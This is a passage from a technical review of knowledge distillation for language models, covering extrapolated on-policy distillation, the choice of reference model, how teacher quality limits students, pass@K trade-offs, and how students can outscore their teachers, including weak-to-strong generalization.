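| One teacher, mathematics | 46.0 | 46.5 | 48.0 |
| One teacher, code | 61.2 | 60.8 | 62.1 |
| Two teachers merged, mathematics | 46.0 | 46.4 | 47.7 |
| Two teachers merged, code | 61.2 | 60.6 | 62.0 |
| 1,200-step teacher, mathematics | 51.9 | 51.7 | 52.2 |
| 1,200-step teacher, code | 63.1 | 62.9 | 64.3 |
| 1,200-step teachers merged, mathematics | 51.9 | 51.9 | 52.5 |
| 1,200-step teachers merged, code | 63.1 | 62.0 | 64.4 |
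| 30-billion teacher, 4-billion student, mathematics | 59.7 | 42.6 | 45.3 |
| 30-billion teacher, 1.7-billion student, mathematics | 59.7 | 23.1 | 25.4 |

In the merging experiments, a single student learned from both teachers, each of which graded the student's answers to prompts from its own field. The ExOPD student beat each teacher's average in that teacher's field. Fine-tuning on the teachers' answers scored below both teachers, with 44.3% in mathematics and 60.8% in code. Another method, ExPO, uses no distillation. It averages the two teachers' weights and then moves the result further from the original model's weights. ExPO had the best code average, 62.6%, but reached only 45.0% in mathematics.

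The last two rows show results with a much larger teacher. Extrapolation improved on standard distillation by 2.7 and 2.3 points, but both students stayed far below the teacher, even though the optimum of their objective lay beyond it. When a student is this far behind, extrapolation helps by pushing it harder in a useful direction, and the location of the ceiling hardly matters.

### How much weight the margins can bear

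Each of the four mathematics benchmarks has 30 problems, so a 2.0-point lead over the teacher equals about two and a half problems out of 120. Each model answers every problem 32 times, for 3,840 answers in total, so the difference between two models has a standard error from sampling of at most about 1.1 points. The 2.0-point lead is larger than that, but the 0.3-point lead over the longer-trained teacher is well within it. Sampling more answers would not reduce the uncertainty from the choice of problems or from variation between training runs. Yang and colleagues also chose λ = 1.25 using results on the same benchmarks.

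Standard distillation trains the student to match the teacher, yet its student finished 0.5 points above the teacher in mathematics, so a lead of that size can arise without extrapolation. *D²-OPD* (Fang, Wang and Pei, 2026) reports two runs of what should be the same objective, one labelled standard distillation and the other ExOPD with λ set to 1. The two runs averaged 27.6% and 26.1% on three mathematics benchmarks. That 1.5-point difference is as large as ExOPD's lead over standard distillation in Yang and colleagues' main experiment.

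In mathematics, a longer-trained teacher reached 51.9% after 1,200 steps of reinforcement learning, well above the 48.0% of the student that had extrapolated from the earlier teacher. With this stronger teacher, ExOPD's lead over its teacher shrank from 2.0 points to 0.3. This would make sense if extrapolation mostly gives the student gains that the teacher would get from further training anyway. In code, however, the lead grew from 0.9 points to 1.2 with a longer-trained teacher.

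*REOPD* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2026) repeated the single-teacher experiments with the same student. In mathematics, ExOPD had a similar lead, scoring 47.5% against 46.3% for standard distillation and 46.0% for the teacher. In code, it did worst, scoring 61.7% against 62.6% for standard distillation and 63.5% for the teacher. (The code benchmarks were weighted by number of tasks, so these averages aren't comparable with the earlier ones.) Raising λ to 1.5 brought the code score to 63.6%, just above the teacher's, but the best λ for mathematics was 1.25. A developer who has to search for the right λ with a test set is using more information than the teacher supplies.

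Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the least favourable results in *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination*. They used four small models as students, each with a teacher made from the same model by reinforcement learning. They trained each student three times with λ = 1.25, using a different random seed each time. The table shows averages on three mathematics benchmarks.

| Student | Before training | Teacher | Standard distillation | ExOPD |
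|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 39.0 | 55.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.8 | 65.6 | 59.2 | 48.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.0 | 13.0 | 1.1 | 7.0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 15.1 | 18.0 | 12.9 | 12.2 |

ExOPD fell short of the teacher every time. In the three cases where reinforcement learning had improved the teacher by only 3 to 6 points, ExOPD left the student no better than before training, and it left Qwen3-4B 14 points worse. Standard distillation also made these three students worse, so extrapolation can't be the only problem with this set-up.

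Li and colleagues attribute ExOPD's failure to noise. Each update relies on the log-ratio of the one token the student sampled, and the variance of the extrapolated part grows with (λ − 1)². This variance persists even after the student has matched the teacher, so it would limit what training reaches even if the optimum were excellent. On the R1-Distill pair, they measured a 12.6-fold rise in variance between λ = 1 and λ = 2, and accuracy fell from 52.9% to 46.2%.

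Noise explains the drop at λ = 1.25 less well. In the paper's measurements, the variance falls slightly to a minimum near λ = 1.14 as λ increases. Since the variance is quadratic in λ, it returns to its starting level only at about 1.28. At 1.25 the updates should therefore be no noisier than in standard distillation, yet the student lost 3 points. Some of the loss probably comes from the direction in which the extra term pushes the updates.

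### Which reference model to measure from

The reference model cancels out in standard distillation, where λ is 1, but it determines where the optimum lies when λ has any other value. If the teacher was trained from the student's starting model, that starting model is the natural reference, because the log-ratio then contains only what the teacher's extra training changed. If the teacher is a larger model, the reference could be either the student's starting model or the teacher's earlier version.

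Yang and colleagues argue for the second option, measuring from the teacher's original model before reinforcement learning. The difference between a large teacher and a small student combines the effects of the teacher's reinforcement learning with differences in knowledge, size and habits of expression, and the theory gives no reason to treat that mixture as a reward. In tests with the two 4-billion-parameter teachers and a 1.7-billion-parameter student, measuring from the teachers' original model gave better results than measuring from the student in both mathematics and code. However, developers need a copy of the original model, which companies often don't release, and have to run it on every answer.

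Fang, Wang and Pei found a larger difference. ExOPD scored higher than standard distillation when the reference was the teacher's own base model, by 4.5 points in one pairing (32.1% vs. 27.6%) and 5.8 in another (20.0% vs. 14.2%). In a third pairing, they had no earlier version of the teacher, so they used the student's starting model as the reference, and ExOPD scored 5.1 points lower (33.8% vs. 38.9%). The pairings also differed in model size, and each result comes from one training run, so the reference model may not be the whole cause.

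Measuring from the student can still work. Yang and colleagues did so with their 30-billion-parameter teacher and gained more than 2 points with each student. The teacher's model family may also matter. In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*, Fang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested ExOPD on Qwen3 students. It gained 1.3 to 4.3 points over standard distillation in four pairings with Qwen3 teachers, but with a teacher from Xiaomi's MiMo family, it lowered the student's average from 50.7% to 44.4%.

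Their analysis of individual tokens suggests that the reward can put too much weight on style. They compared a 1.7-billion-parameter student with a 4-billion-parameter teacher before distillation, and sorted the tokens of the student's answers by type. The average size of the log-ratio was 1.23 for style tokens, such as formatting and discourse words, and 0.35 for mathematical tokens. ExOPD amplifies this log-ratio when the student's starting model is the reference, so on average it pushes a style token 3.5 times as hard as a mathematical one. But mathematical tokens were about eight times as common, so they probably still accounted for more of the total push.

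In *On-Policy Delta Distillation*, Heo, Hwang and colleagues (2026) give an example in which the two reference models produce opposite signals. They computed token log-ratios for a deliberately wrong answer, in which water turns into steam as it cools from 5°C to −5°C. With the student as the reference, the words "into steam" received a positive signal, because the teacher gave the wrong reasoning a low probability but the student gave it an even lower one. The same words received a negative signal when the reference was the teacher's own base model, because reasoning training had made the teacher less likely to write them. A student would rarely write such an answer by itself, so the example shows the mechanism but not how often it matters.

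The method Li and colleagues propose in place of ExOPD allows a more direct test of whether the direction matters. It trains the student's internal activations towards a point beyond the teacher's, on the line from the original model's activations to the teacher's. On the R1-Distill pair, training towards the teacher's own activations gave 54.5%, and training towards a point beyond them gave 56.4%, just above the teacher's 55.3%. An equally large step in a random direction gave 55.0%, and a step computed from an unrelated model gave 54.8%. Most of the gain therefore depended on following the change that reinforcement learning had made.

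Even a mostly correct direction can be badly wrong for rare tokens. Suppose a useless token has a probability of 0.00001 under the reference model and 0.001 under the teacher. The hundredfold increase may be an accident of training, and it does little harm in the teacher, which writes the token about once in 1,000 positions. The optimum writes it about 3 times in 1,000 positions at λ = 1.25, 10 times at λ = 1.5, and about 91 times at λ = 2. Fang, Wang and Pei prove a general version, in which the error in the log-ratio is tiny on average under the teacher but the extrapolated optimum still puts substantial probability on tokens the teacher almost never writes. If those tokens prolong or repeat the reasoning, this could also explain why answers get longer under ExOPD.

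To fix this, they cap the distance between the optimum and the teacher at every position, however large the log-ratio is. In their first pairing, the full method scored 47.2%, compared with 43.3% without the cap and 34.2% without extrapolation. Sun and colleagues instead weaken the extra term wherever the student and teacher disagree strongly about a token. Without this weighting, their mathematics score fell from 47.7% to 43.4%. Neither safeguard can detect an error when the teacher is confident in it and the student agrees.

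## How close to the teacher students get

Standard on-policy distillation would bring a student to its teacher's level if fully optimised, but most students fall short. The smallest student in the ExOPD experiments finished 34 points below its 30-billion-parameter teacher. A small model may lack the capacity to reproduce everything a large one does. The training prompts may also cover only some of the teacher's skills, and small errors can compound over a long answer.

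In 2023, when distillation usually meant fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers, Gudibande and colleagues doubted in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that it transferred much skill. Song and Zheng cite the paper for its warning that a student can closely imitate a teacher's style of answering and still lack the teacher's competence. Later work shows that students can gain competence too, at least on tasks the training covers. For *In Good GRACEs* (2025), Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on solutions to grade-school math problems. The model solved 4% of the test problems after training on its own solutions and about 52% after training on the best teacher's. On-policy distillation has since changed the method as well.

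The warning still holds for skills that the training prompts don't exercise. The objective averages over those prompts, so if none of them involves geometry, a student can reach the optimum without learning the teacher's geometry. Even the wording of the prompts matters. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) distilled twice on the same math problems, changing only the instructions around each problem. The student scored higher on all three benchmarks when the instructions matched those from the teacher's own training. Using the same problems as the teacher's training also helped, but it made the student's choices much less varied.

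### How errors compound

The standard argument for on-policy training comes from research on imitation learning, which Song and Zheng trace to 2011. Suppose an answer has T tokens, and the student gets each token wrong with probability ε when the text before it is the teacher's. A student trained only on the teacher's text has not practiced continuing after a mistake, so in the worst case it gets every later token wrong too. The first mistake then leads to about T/2 wrong tokens on average. It can happen at any of the T tokens, with probability about ε at each, so the expected number of wrong tokens is about εT²/2 when εT is small.

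On-policy training gives the student practice in continuing from its own mistakes. If it learns to recover within a fixed number of tokens, the expected damage grows only in proportion to εT, where ε must be the error rate on the student's own text. The table shows the two extremes for one mistake in 10,000 tokens.

| Length of answer | Wrong tokens if the student never recovers | Wrong tokens if it recovers at once |
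|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 48 | 0.1 |
| 2,000 | 187 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 3,679 | 1 |

Real students recover from many of their mistakes even without practice, so the T² growth is a worst case. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) tested how much this practice matters by varying the source of the training text while keeping everything else fixed. They distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama teachers into 1-billion-parameter students on medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning. The best on-policy set-up averaged 72% and the best off-policy one 73%. The direction of the KL divergence mattered more. Forward KL gave 71% to 73% in every set-up, while reverse KL gave anywhere from 35% to 72%.

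The teachers' answers in those tasks averaged only 94 to 135 tokens, so errors had little chance to compound. When Piskorz and colleagues switched to math problems with answers of about 622 tokens, on-policy training with reverse KL scored highest, but they ran each set-up only once. On-policy students also did better on a harder version of the arithmetic task, with four numbers to combine instead of three, but that advantage did not reliably last through a further round of reinforcement learning. The evidence therefore fits the theory for long answers but doesn't justify on-policy training for short ones.

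On-policy distillation has its own problem with long answers. The εT argument assumes that the teacher can continue well from the student's mistakes. Li and colleagues tested this by cutting off student answers at different lengths and letting the teacher finish them. After 1,000 tokens of the student's text, the teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's, but after 16,000 tokens it was only 2 points higher. They used only answers longer than 16,000 tokens, many of which had probably gone badly wrong, so the decline may be slower in ordinary answers.

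Training showed a similar pattern. Students learned best when the team capped answers at 3,000 or 7,000 tokens. With caps of 10,000 and 15,000, training became unstable late in the run. In the 15,000-token run, the instability began at the ends of answers and spread towards their beginnings.

### What makes a useful teacher

Li and colleagues found that on-policy distillation succeeds only if the teacher reasons in a way compatible with the student's reasoning and has something new to teach.

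To test compatibility, the researchers paired a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with each of two 4-billion-parameter teachers that had similar benchmark scores. One was Qwen's own chat model, and the other was a base model, like the student, that the team had trained further with reinforcement learning. The second teacher gave better results. At the start of training, its 16 most likely next tokens also overlapped more with the student's.

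The less compatible teacher became more useful when the team fine-tuned the student on 200,000 of that teacher's answers before starting on-policy distillation. This student performed much better than one trained with on-policy distillation alone, although it also had more training in total.

Some larger teachers fail because they offer the student nothing new. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) later measured gains across six math benchmarks for several of the same pairs. DeepSeek trained R1-Distill-1.5B and R1-Distill-7B with the same recipe. JustRL-1.5B and Skywork-OR1-Math-7B are the 1.5B and 7B models, respectively, after further reinforcement learning.

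| Student | Teacher | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | 0.2 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | 3.5 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | JustRL-1.5B | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning | 15.3 |

In Li and colleagues' experiments, a student trained to match JustRL-1.5B, a teacher no larger than itself, closed more than 80% of the gap to that teacher. The student learned almost nothing from a larger model produced with the same training recipe.

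The new material that students learn seems to be a way of reasoning rather than a stock of correct answers. Yang and colleagues distilled on 7,000 problems that both candidate teachers had solved, and separately on 7,000 that both had failed. JustRL-1.5B raised its student's average by 4.4 points with the solved problems and by 6.1 with the failed ones. R1-Distill-7B didn't improve its student with either set. Each teacher had only one attempt per problem, so it could probably have solved some of the "failed" ones on another try. Even so, the result suggests that a teacher can demonstrate useful reasoning while getting the answer wrong.

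Li and colleagues found that in successful runs, the overlap between the student's and teacher's 16 most likely tokens rose from about 72% to 91%, while in failing runs it barely moved. The shared tokens carried 97% to 99% of the probability in both models, and training on them alone worked about as well as training on all 16 of the student's top tokens. Most of the learning therefore consists of reweighting tokens to which the student already gives high probability.

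Yang and colleagues show that the student also learns how certain to be at each position. They built an artificial teacher that ranked tokens exactly as the student did but matched JustRL-1.5B's certainty at each position. In 100 steps, the student gained 2.2 points from this teacher, without learning to prefer different tokens, and 4.8 from the real JustRL-1.5B.

Compatibility and novelty can conflict, because a teacher very similar to the student has little to add. In Yang and colleagues' ten pairings, students gained more when their pattern of certainty before training was less like the teacher's. Most of these teachers came from the student's own model family, so the comparison is weak evidence about teachers that reason very differently. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also lists mismatch between student and teacher as one cause of failure.

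### The reverse experiment

Li and colleagues then reversed the successful pairing, making JustRL-1.5B the student and its earlier version, R1-Distill-1.5B, the teacher. The student fell back almost exactly to its score before reinforcement learning. This is expected, since the objective's optimum is a copy of the weaker teacher.

They then repeated the experiment with R1-Distill-7B, which scored slightly higher than the student. The student again lost the gains from its earlier training, falling to the same level along almost the same path as it had with a much lower-scoring teacher.

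Reinforcement learning had given the student useful habits that neither teacher shared, and the reward penalises such habits whether or not they help solve problems. Li and colleagues conclude that the two teachers set nearly the same targets on the student's text, despite their difference in size.

The ceiling is the teacher's probability distribution, and a benchmark score is only one number calculated from it. If the student had matched R1-Distill-7B completely, it would also have matched its score, but it stopped at about the level of R1-Distill-1.5B, a model of that size trained with the same recipe. A developer who chooses a teacher by its score can therefore make a student worse, even when the teacher scores higher than the student.

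The larger teacher's reward was informative despite the failure. In the original direction, with R1-Distill-1.5B as the student, Li and colleagues found that a right answer got a higher average reward than a wrong one about 75% of the time with R1-Distill-7B as the teacher and 73% of the time with JustRL-1.5B. Yet only JustRL-1.5B improved the student. The researchers suggest that the larger teacher's signals at different tokens partly cancel out, but they haven't tested this.

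### Why a stronger teacher can be a worse one

The same problem occurs when students train on their teachers' text. Panigrahi and colleagues compared 15 teachers for a 1-billion-parameter student, each at several levels of randomness in its answers. The correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its student's was only 0.11. The most accurate teacher, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, produced a student that scored 44.5%, 7.7 points below the best student.

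A score called GRACE helps choose a teacher without training a student on each one. It uses a sample of the teacher's answers to calculate how training on each would change the student's parameters. Teachers score well if these changes are small and consistent across answers, and together cover many directions. GRACE had a correlation of 0.86 with the student's final accuracy, and the teacher it selected produced a student within 0.3 points of the best. Its advantage over choosing the most accurate teacher was smaller for a 3-billion-parameter student on harder problems, where the student finished 3.9 points below the best with GRACE's choice and 5.9 points below with the most accurate teacher.

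Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured the effect of teacher quality in pre-training. They trained models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on web text, with the teacher's token probabilities as the student's target. They measured each model's loss, which is the average of −ln of the probability it gives to the actual next token, so lower is better. Their formula for the student's loss is

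$$L_S=L_T+g\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma},\qquad g=\frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{d_1\tilde{L}_S}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1f_1}$$

Here L_S is the student's loss, L_T is the teacher's loss, N_S is the student's number of parameters, and D_S is the number of tokens the student trains on. L̃_S is the loss the same student would reach by training directly on the text. The other letters are positive constants that the team estimated from its runs.

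With a large enough student and enough data, the second term shrinks towards zero and the student's loss approaches the teacher's. For a limited student, a better teacher lowers L_T but also raises g, because the better teacher is harder to imitate. If a better teacher lowers L_T from 2.5 to 2.3 but raises the second term from 0.2 to 0.5, the student's loss rises from 2.7 to 2.8. Beyond some point, then, improving the teacher makes the student worse, which is called the *capacity gap*.

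*Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) proposed that the student's size predicts the best teacher's size. Busbridge and colleagues later found that a teacher's size matters only because it affects the teacher's loss, and that the best teacher also depends on how much data the student trains on. The same student can benefit from a better teacher when it trains on more data.

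The formula always predicts that a student will have a higher loss than its teacher, because its second term is always positive. In the experiments, however, some students had a lower loss than their teachers. The experiments also found that, with enough data or computing power, training directly on the text did at least as well as distillation, because the text doesn't have the teacher's limitations.

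Busbridge and colleagues didn't test on-policy distillation. A capacity gap also can't fully explain the failures described above, because Skywork-OR1-Math-7B did improve the small student, even though it was derived from R1-Distill-7B and is the same size.

### One attempt or a thousand

Average accuracy is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Developers who can check answers may care more about *pass@K*, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its pass@K for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^K.

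The two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose distillation doubles a student's accuracy on an easier problem but makes it ten times less likely to solve a hard one:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the easier problem | 30% | 60% |
| Accuracy on the hard problem | 1% | 0.1% |
| Average accuracy | 15.5% | 30.1% |
| Average pass@100 | 82% | 55% |

With 100 attempts, the student was already almost certain to solve the easier problem, so only the loss on the hard one matters.

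In *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling*, Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in eight pairs of students and teachers. Distillation raised average accuracy in all eight. With up to 1,024 attempts per problem, three of the four math students did worse than before distillation, by 7.9, 4.0 and 2.5 points, while the fourth gained 4.3 points. On programming and factual questions, all four students still did better than before distillation, with pass@K gains of 7.2 to 17.8 points.

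The loss of success with many attempts is therefore common in mathematics but not a general result of distillation. The smaller losses are also uncertain. The math benchmarks contain 130 problems in total, so a drop of 2.5 points is three or four problems. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 36% chance of failing all 1,024, so chance could change whether a few problems count as solved.

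Much of the gain in average accuracy comes from questions the student could already solve some of the time. On one competition question, which asks for the number of digits in a large product, a student was correct in 221 of 1,024 attempts before distillation and in 893 afterwards. Its accuracy on that question rose by 66 points, but its pass@1024 did not change.

A student can lose accuracy on hard problems even when its teacher is better at them. Ge and colleagues constructed an example with two problems, each with three possible answers, in which the teacher is more likely than the student to be right on both. On the hard problem, the student gives the right answer with probability 0.001 and the teacher with 0.002. Both favour the same wrong answer, the student with probability 0.899 and the teacher with 0.997. The student gives the third answer with probability 0.1, and the teacher almost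 never gives it.

Reverse KL weights each answer by the student's own probability, so it barely reinforces the rare right answer. Most of the probability it takes from the third answer goes to the popular wrong one. After one training step, the student's accuracy falls from 0.100% to 0.097% on the hard problem and rises from 30.0% to 30.6% on the easier one. Average accuracy therefore rises, but pass@1024 falls. Both would improve if training continued until the student matched the teacher exactly. The drop in pass@1024 in this example comes from incomplete training and doesn't change the objective's ceiling.

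In the real runs, the losses appeared early. After 80 steps, one math student scored 3.1 points higher than its starting model in average accuracy on the 2026 AIME, but 10 points lower in pass@1024. Variants of on-policy distillation, including ExOPD, also raised average accuracy, but several lowered the pass rate over many attempts.

Forward KL may preserve more of the variety in the student's answers, since it penalises the student for assigning low probability to answers the teacher still gives. In Piskorz and colleagues' arithmetic task, students trained on-policy with forward or reverse KL had similar accuracy on a single attempt, but the forward-KL students solved significantly more problems within ten attempts.

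## Beating the teacher by averaging out its random errors

A student can outscore its teacher even when it learns only from the teacher's outputs. The usual explanation is that some of the teacher's errors are random. The wrong answers vary from one sample to the next while the right answer recurs, so a student that learns to give the most common answer avoids many of the teacher's mistakes.

### Gains from decoding and gains from learning

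Suppose a teacher takes a test in which every answer is a single token. On 70% of the questions, it answers correctly 60% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over eight wrong answers. On the other 30%, it answers correctly only 20% of the time, gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, and spreads the remaining 20% over four other wrong answers. Its sampled answers are therefore correct 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48% of the time.

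That score depends on *decoding*, the procedure that turns a model's probabilities into an answer. Software can sharpen the probabilities before sampling by raising each one to the power 1/τ, where τ is the *temperature*, and rescaling them to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At a temperature of 0, the model always gives its most likely answer, which is called greedy decoding.

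| Temperature | Right on the 70% with scattered errors | Right on the 30% with one common error | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 20% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 10% | 69% |
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 0% | 70% |

A student that copied the teacher's probabilities perfectly would score 70% with greedy decoding, 22 points above the teacher's samples. But the teacher would score 70% with greedy decoding too, so the student would have learned nothing that the teacher lacked. Developers could get the same result by sampling the teacher many times and taking the most common answer. Some developers also use this vote as a training reward. The student's lead comes from learning only if it remains when each model uses its best temperature.

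Greedy decoding loses the right answers that sampling occasionally gives to questions with one common error, but it helps overall because scattered errors are more common in this example. If scattered errors affected fewer than a third of the questions, greedy decoding would score below sampling.

The distinction matters for interpreting distillation results, many of which are averages over sampled answers. If training leaves a student's probabilities more concentrated than its teacher's, the student gets some of the benefit of a lower temperature even when both models are sampled at the same temperature. It could then score a point or two higher than the teacher without solving any problem the teacher can't.

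### Learning from many weak players

Combining several teachers can remove errors that are systematic in each one. Suppose four teachers have the accuracy described above, but each most often gives a different wrong answer on the harder questions. On those questions, a student trained on equal amounts of text from all four gives the right answer a probability of 20% and each teacher's most common wrong answer 15%, so with greedy decoding it gets every question right. If all four teachers most often give the same wrong answer, the student's score stays at 70%.

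Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested this idea on chess. They selected games by players rated below a limit from about a billion online games, and trained models with 50 million parameters to predict the next move. The training text gave the moves and results, without ratings or a picture of the board. Each model then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish at three strengths.

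Models trained on players rated up to 1000 or 1300 reached a rating of around 1500 at a temperature of 0.001. They surpassed the limit only at low temperatures. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them at any temperature.

The team proved that the student needs a low temperature to beat its best teacher if every teacher is equally likely to supply the answer to any given question. In that case, the student that minimises its training loss reproduces the average of the teachers' probabilities. Its expected score is then the average of their scores, which can't be higher than the best teacher's. Lowering the temperature replaces this average with something like a vote among the teachers, which can score higher than any of them.

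The difference between a model's ratings at high and low temperature is by definition a gain from decoding, but that gain depends on what the model has already learned. After about 15 moves, most chess positions are not in the training data, so there are no recorded moves to average. The model has to predict from similar positions what weak players would tend to do, and decoding then picks their most likely move.

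Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions. In games played by the model trained on players rated below 1000, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. This fits the idea that weak players make different blunders at critical moments.

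Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure at 1500 to a lack of diversity. In common positions, players below 1000 varied most in their choice of move, players below 1300 varied less, and players below 1500 varied least. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on only three datasets. Zhang and colleagues also note that removing errors this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human ability.

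Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, repeated the test under tighter control. They invented a world of fictional people and places, and simulated experts who each knew a random 20% of the facts and were wrong about the rest. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on paragraphs by 100 of these experts. It answered over 80% of questions correctly with greedy decoding, but only about 20% at a temperature of 1. For a typical fact, about 20 experts agreed on the right answer, while the other 80 gave many different wrong ones.

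Real people often share misconceptions, so Abreu and colleagues also studied students trained on text from experts who write mostly about what they know. Suppose two teachers are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% in the other's, for an average of 60%. If each supplies 80% of the training text in its own field, the student's samples are right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% of the time. The student beats both teachers without a lower sampling temperature because most of its training text in each field comes from the teacher who knows that field better.

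Merging specialist teachers has the same advantage. The student can have a higher average score across tasks than any of its teachers, even if it never beats a specialist at its specialty.

### Students with the same design as the teacher

Evidence of gains from learning goes back to image classifiers. In *Born-Again Neural Networks* (2018), Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues trained a network, then trained a second one of the same design from scratch to match the first one's probabilities. Both networks answered with their most likely class, so decoding couldn't explain a difference in their results.

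On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, one teacher had an error rate of 17.69% and its student 16.69%. With three other networks of the same type, the student improved on the teacher by 0.8 to 1.3 points. On an easier set with ten classes, five of eight students did better than their teachers and three did slightly worse.

These students had an important advantage because their teachers had usually reached 100% accuracy on the training images. The teachers' most likely class was therefore nearly always the true label, so their outputs gave students the right answers and information about which classes look alike. When Furlanello and colleagues tried language models, which fit their training text far less closely, students improved only if they also trained on the real text.

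Qin, Yan and colleagues (2021) found a similar result in search ranking. In *Improving Neural Ranking via Lossless Knowledge Distillation*, they trained student models with the same design as their teacher to rank documents. On a standard measure of ranking quality, the teacher scored 50.92. A student that learned from both the teacher and human relevance labels scored 51.56, but one that learned from the teacher alone scored 50.53.

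In 2020, Hossein Mobahi, Mehrdad Farajtabar and Peter Bartlett explained the gains from this kind of self-distillation as *regularisation*, which means keeping a model from fitting every detail of its data. A simplified version uses ridge regression, which multiplies each pattern in the data by d/(d + c), where d is the pattern's strength and c is a penalty the developer chooses. Each round of distillation applies the factor again, so weak patterns shrink fastest.

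Suppose the data contain a true pattern of size 10 with d = 9, and noise of size 4 with d = 1. With c = 1, every round keeps 90% of the true pattern and 50% of the noise:

| Model | True pattern kept | Noise kept | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 9.00 | 2.0 | 5.00 |
| Student | 8.10 | 1.0 | 4.61 |
| Student's student | 7.29 | 0.5 | 7.59 |

The first student beats its teacher because it loses more noise than signal. The next student loses too much signal. However, the student in this example beats only a badly tuned teacher, since a teacher trained with a penalty of 1.4 would have had an error of 4.59 without distillation.

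The regularisation account fits several of the image results. Gains levelled off after a few generations. *Even your Teacher Needs Guidance* (2021) found that true labels dampen the regularisation, and all four CIFAR-100 networks described above did improve less when the true labels were added to the teacher's outputs.

The improvement may also have other explanations. *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing* (2020) attributes it to teachers that become less certain and more varied in their predictions with each generation. When Furlanello and colleagues shuffled the teacher's probabilities among all classes except its first choice, the average gain on CIFAR-100 fell from 0.99 points to 0.38. Most of the benefit therefore depended on which other classes the teacher gave more probability, but some came from its uncertainty alone.

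Averaging several independent models works better than averaging a chain of students. *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) found that a combination of successive born-again networks performed worse than a combination of networks trained separately from scratch. One likely reason is that networks trained on one another's outputs share more errors.

### Strong students with weak teachers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked what happens when the student is much more capable than its teacher. The OpenAI team used the experiment as a stand-in for a future problem, in which people will have to supervise models that surpass them. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and fine-tuned a large model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct labels. Their measure is the *performance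 gap recovered*:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{teacher}}{\text{student trained on correct labels}-\text{teacher}}$$

In one image experiment, the teacher scored 56.6%, the student 64.2%, and the same student trained on correct labels 74.9%. The student recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between the teacher's score and its own score with correct labels, a PGR of 42%. A higher PGR doesn't always mean a better model. A less capable student scored only 60.7% but had a PGR of 58%, because it would have scored just 63.7% with correct labels.

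The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, and the results varied by task:

| Task | Performance gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | near zero with the smallest teachers, over 40% for some teachers close to the student's size |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | about 10%, almost never over 20% |

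Adding a term to the objective that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions raised the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80% when the gap between teacher and student was largest. It didn't help on every task. In a follow-up, the research group EleutherAI tested several methods, and only a version of this term showed possible signs of consistent improvement. A student trained this way also learns from its own predictions, in addition to the teacher's labels.

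Even without the extra term, averaging can't be the whole explanation. The large model had learned a great deal in pre-training, and the weak labels may mainly have indicated which of its abilities to use. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) develops this account mathematically, with a student that has useful features before it sees the teacher's labels. Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic because the pre-training data included plenty of human work at the level they wanted to elicit. Abilities beyond the human level may be harder to elicit.

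The teacher still set the ceiling for this objective. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, a student fitted to the weak labels should imitate the teacher perfectly, which would give a PGR of zero. When the gap between teacher and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before it had seen all the data once. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language benchmarks, but finding that moment requires correct labels.

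### Why some errors don't transfer

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that the student's gain is at least as large as its *misfit*, the remaining disagreement with the teacher after training:

$$\text{student's error}\le\text{teacher's error}-\text{misfit}$$

The proof applies only when error is measured as the average squared difference, the student can represent the true answer, and the set of possible students is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two possible students is also a possible student. These conditions can hold when developers train only a model's last layer.

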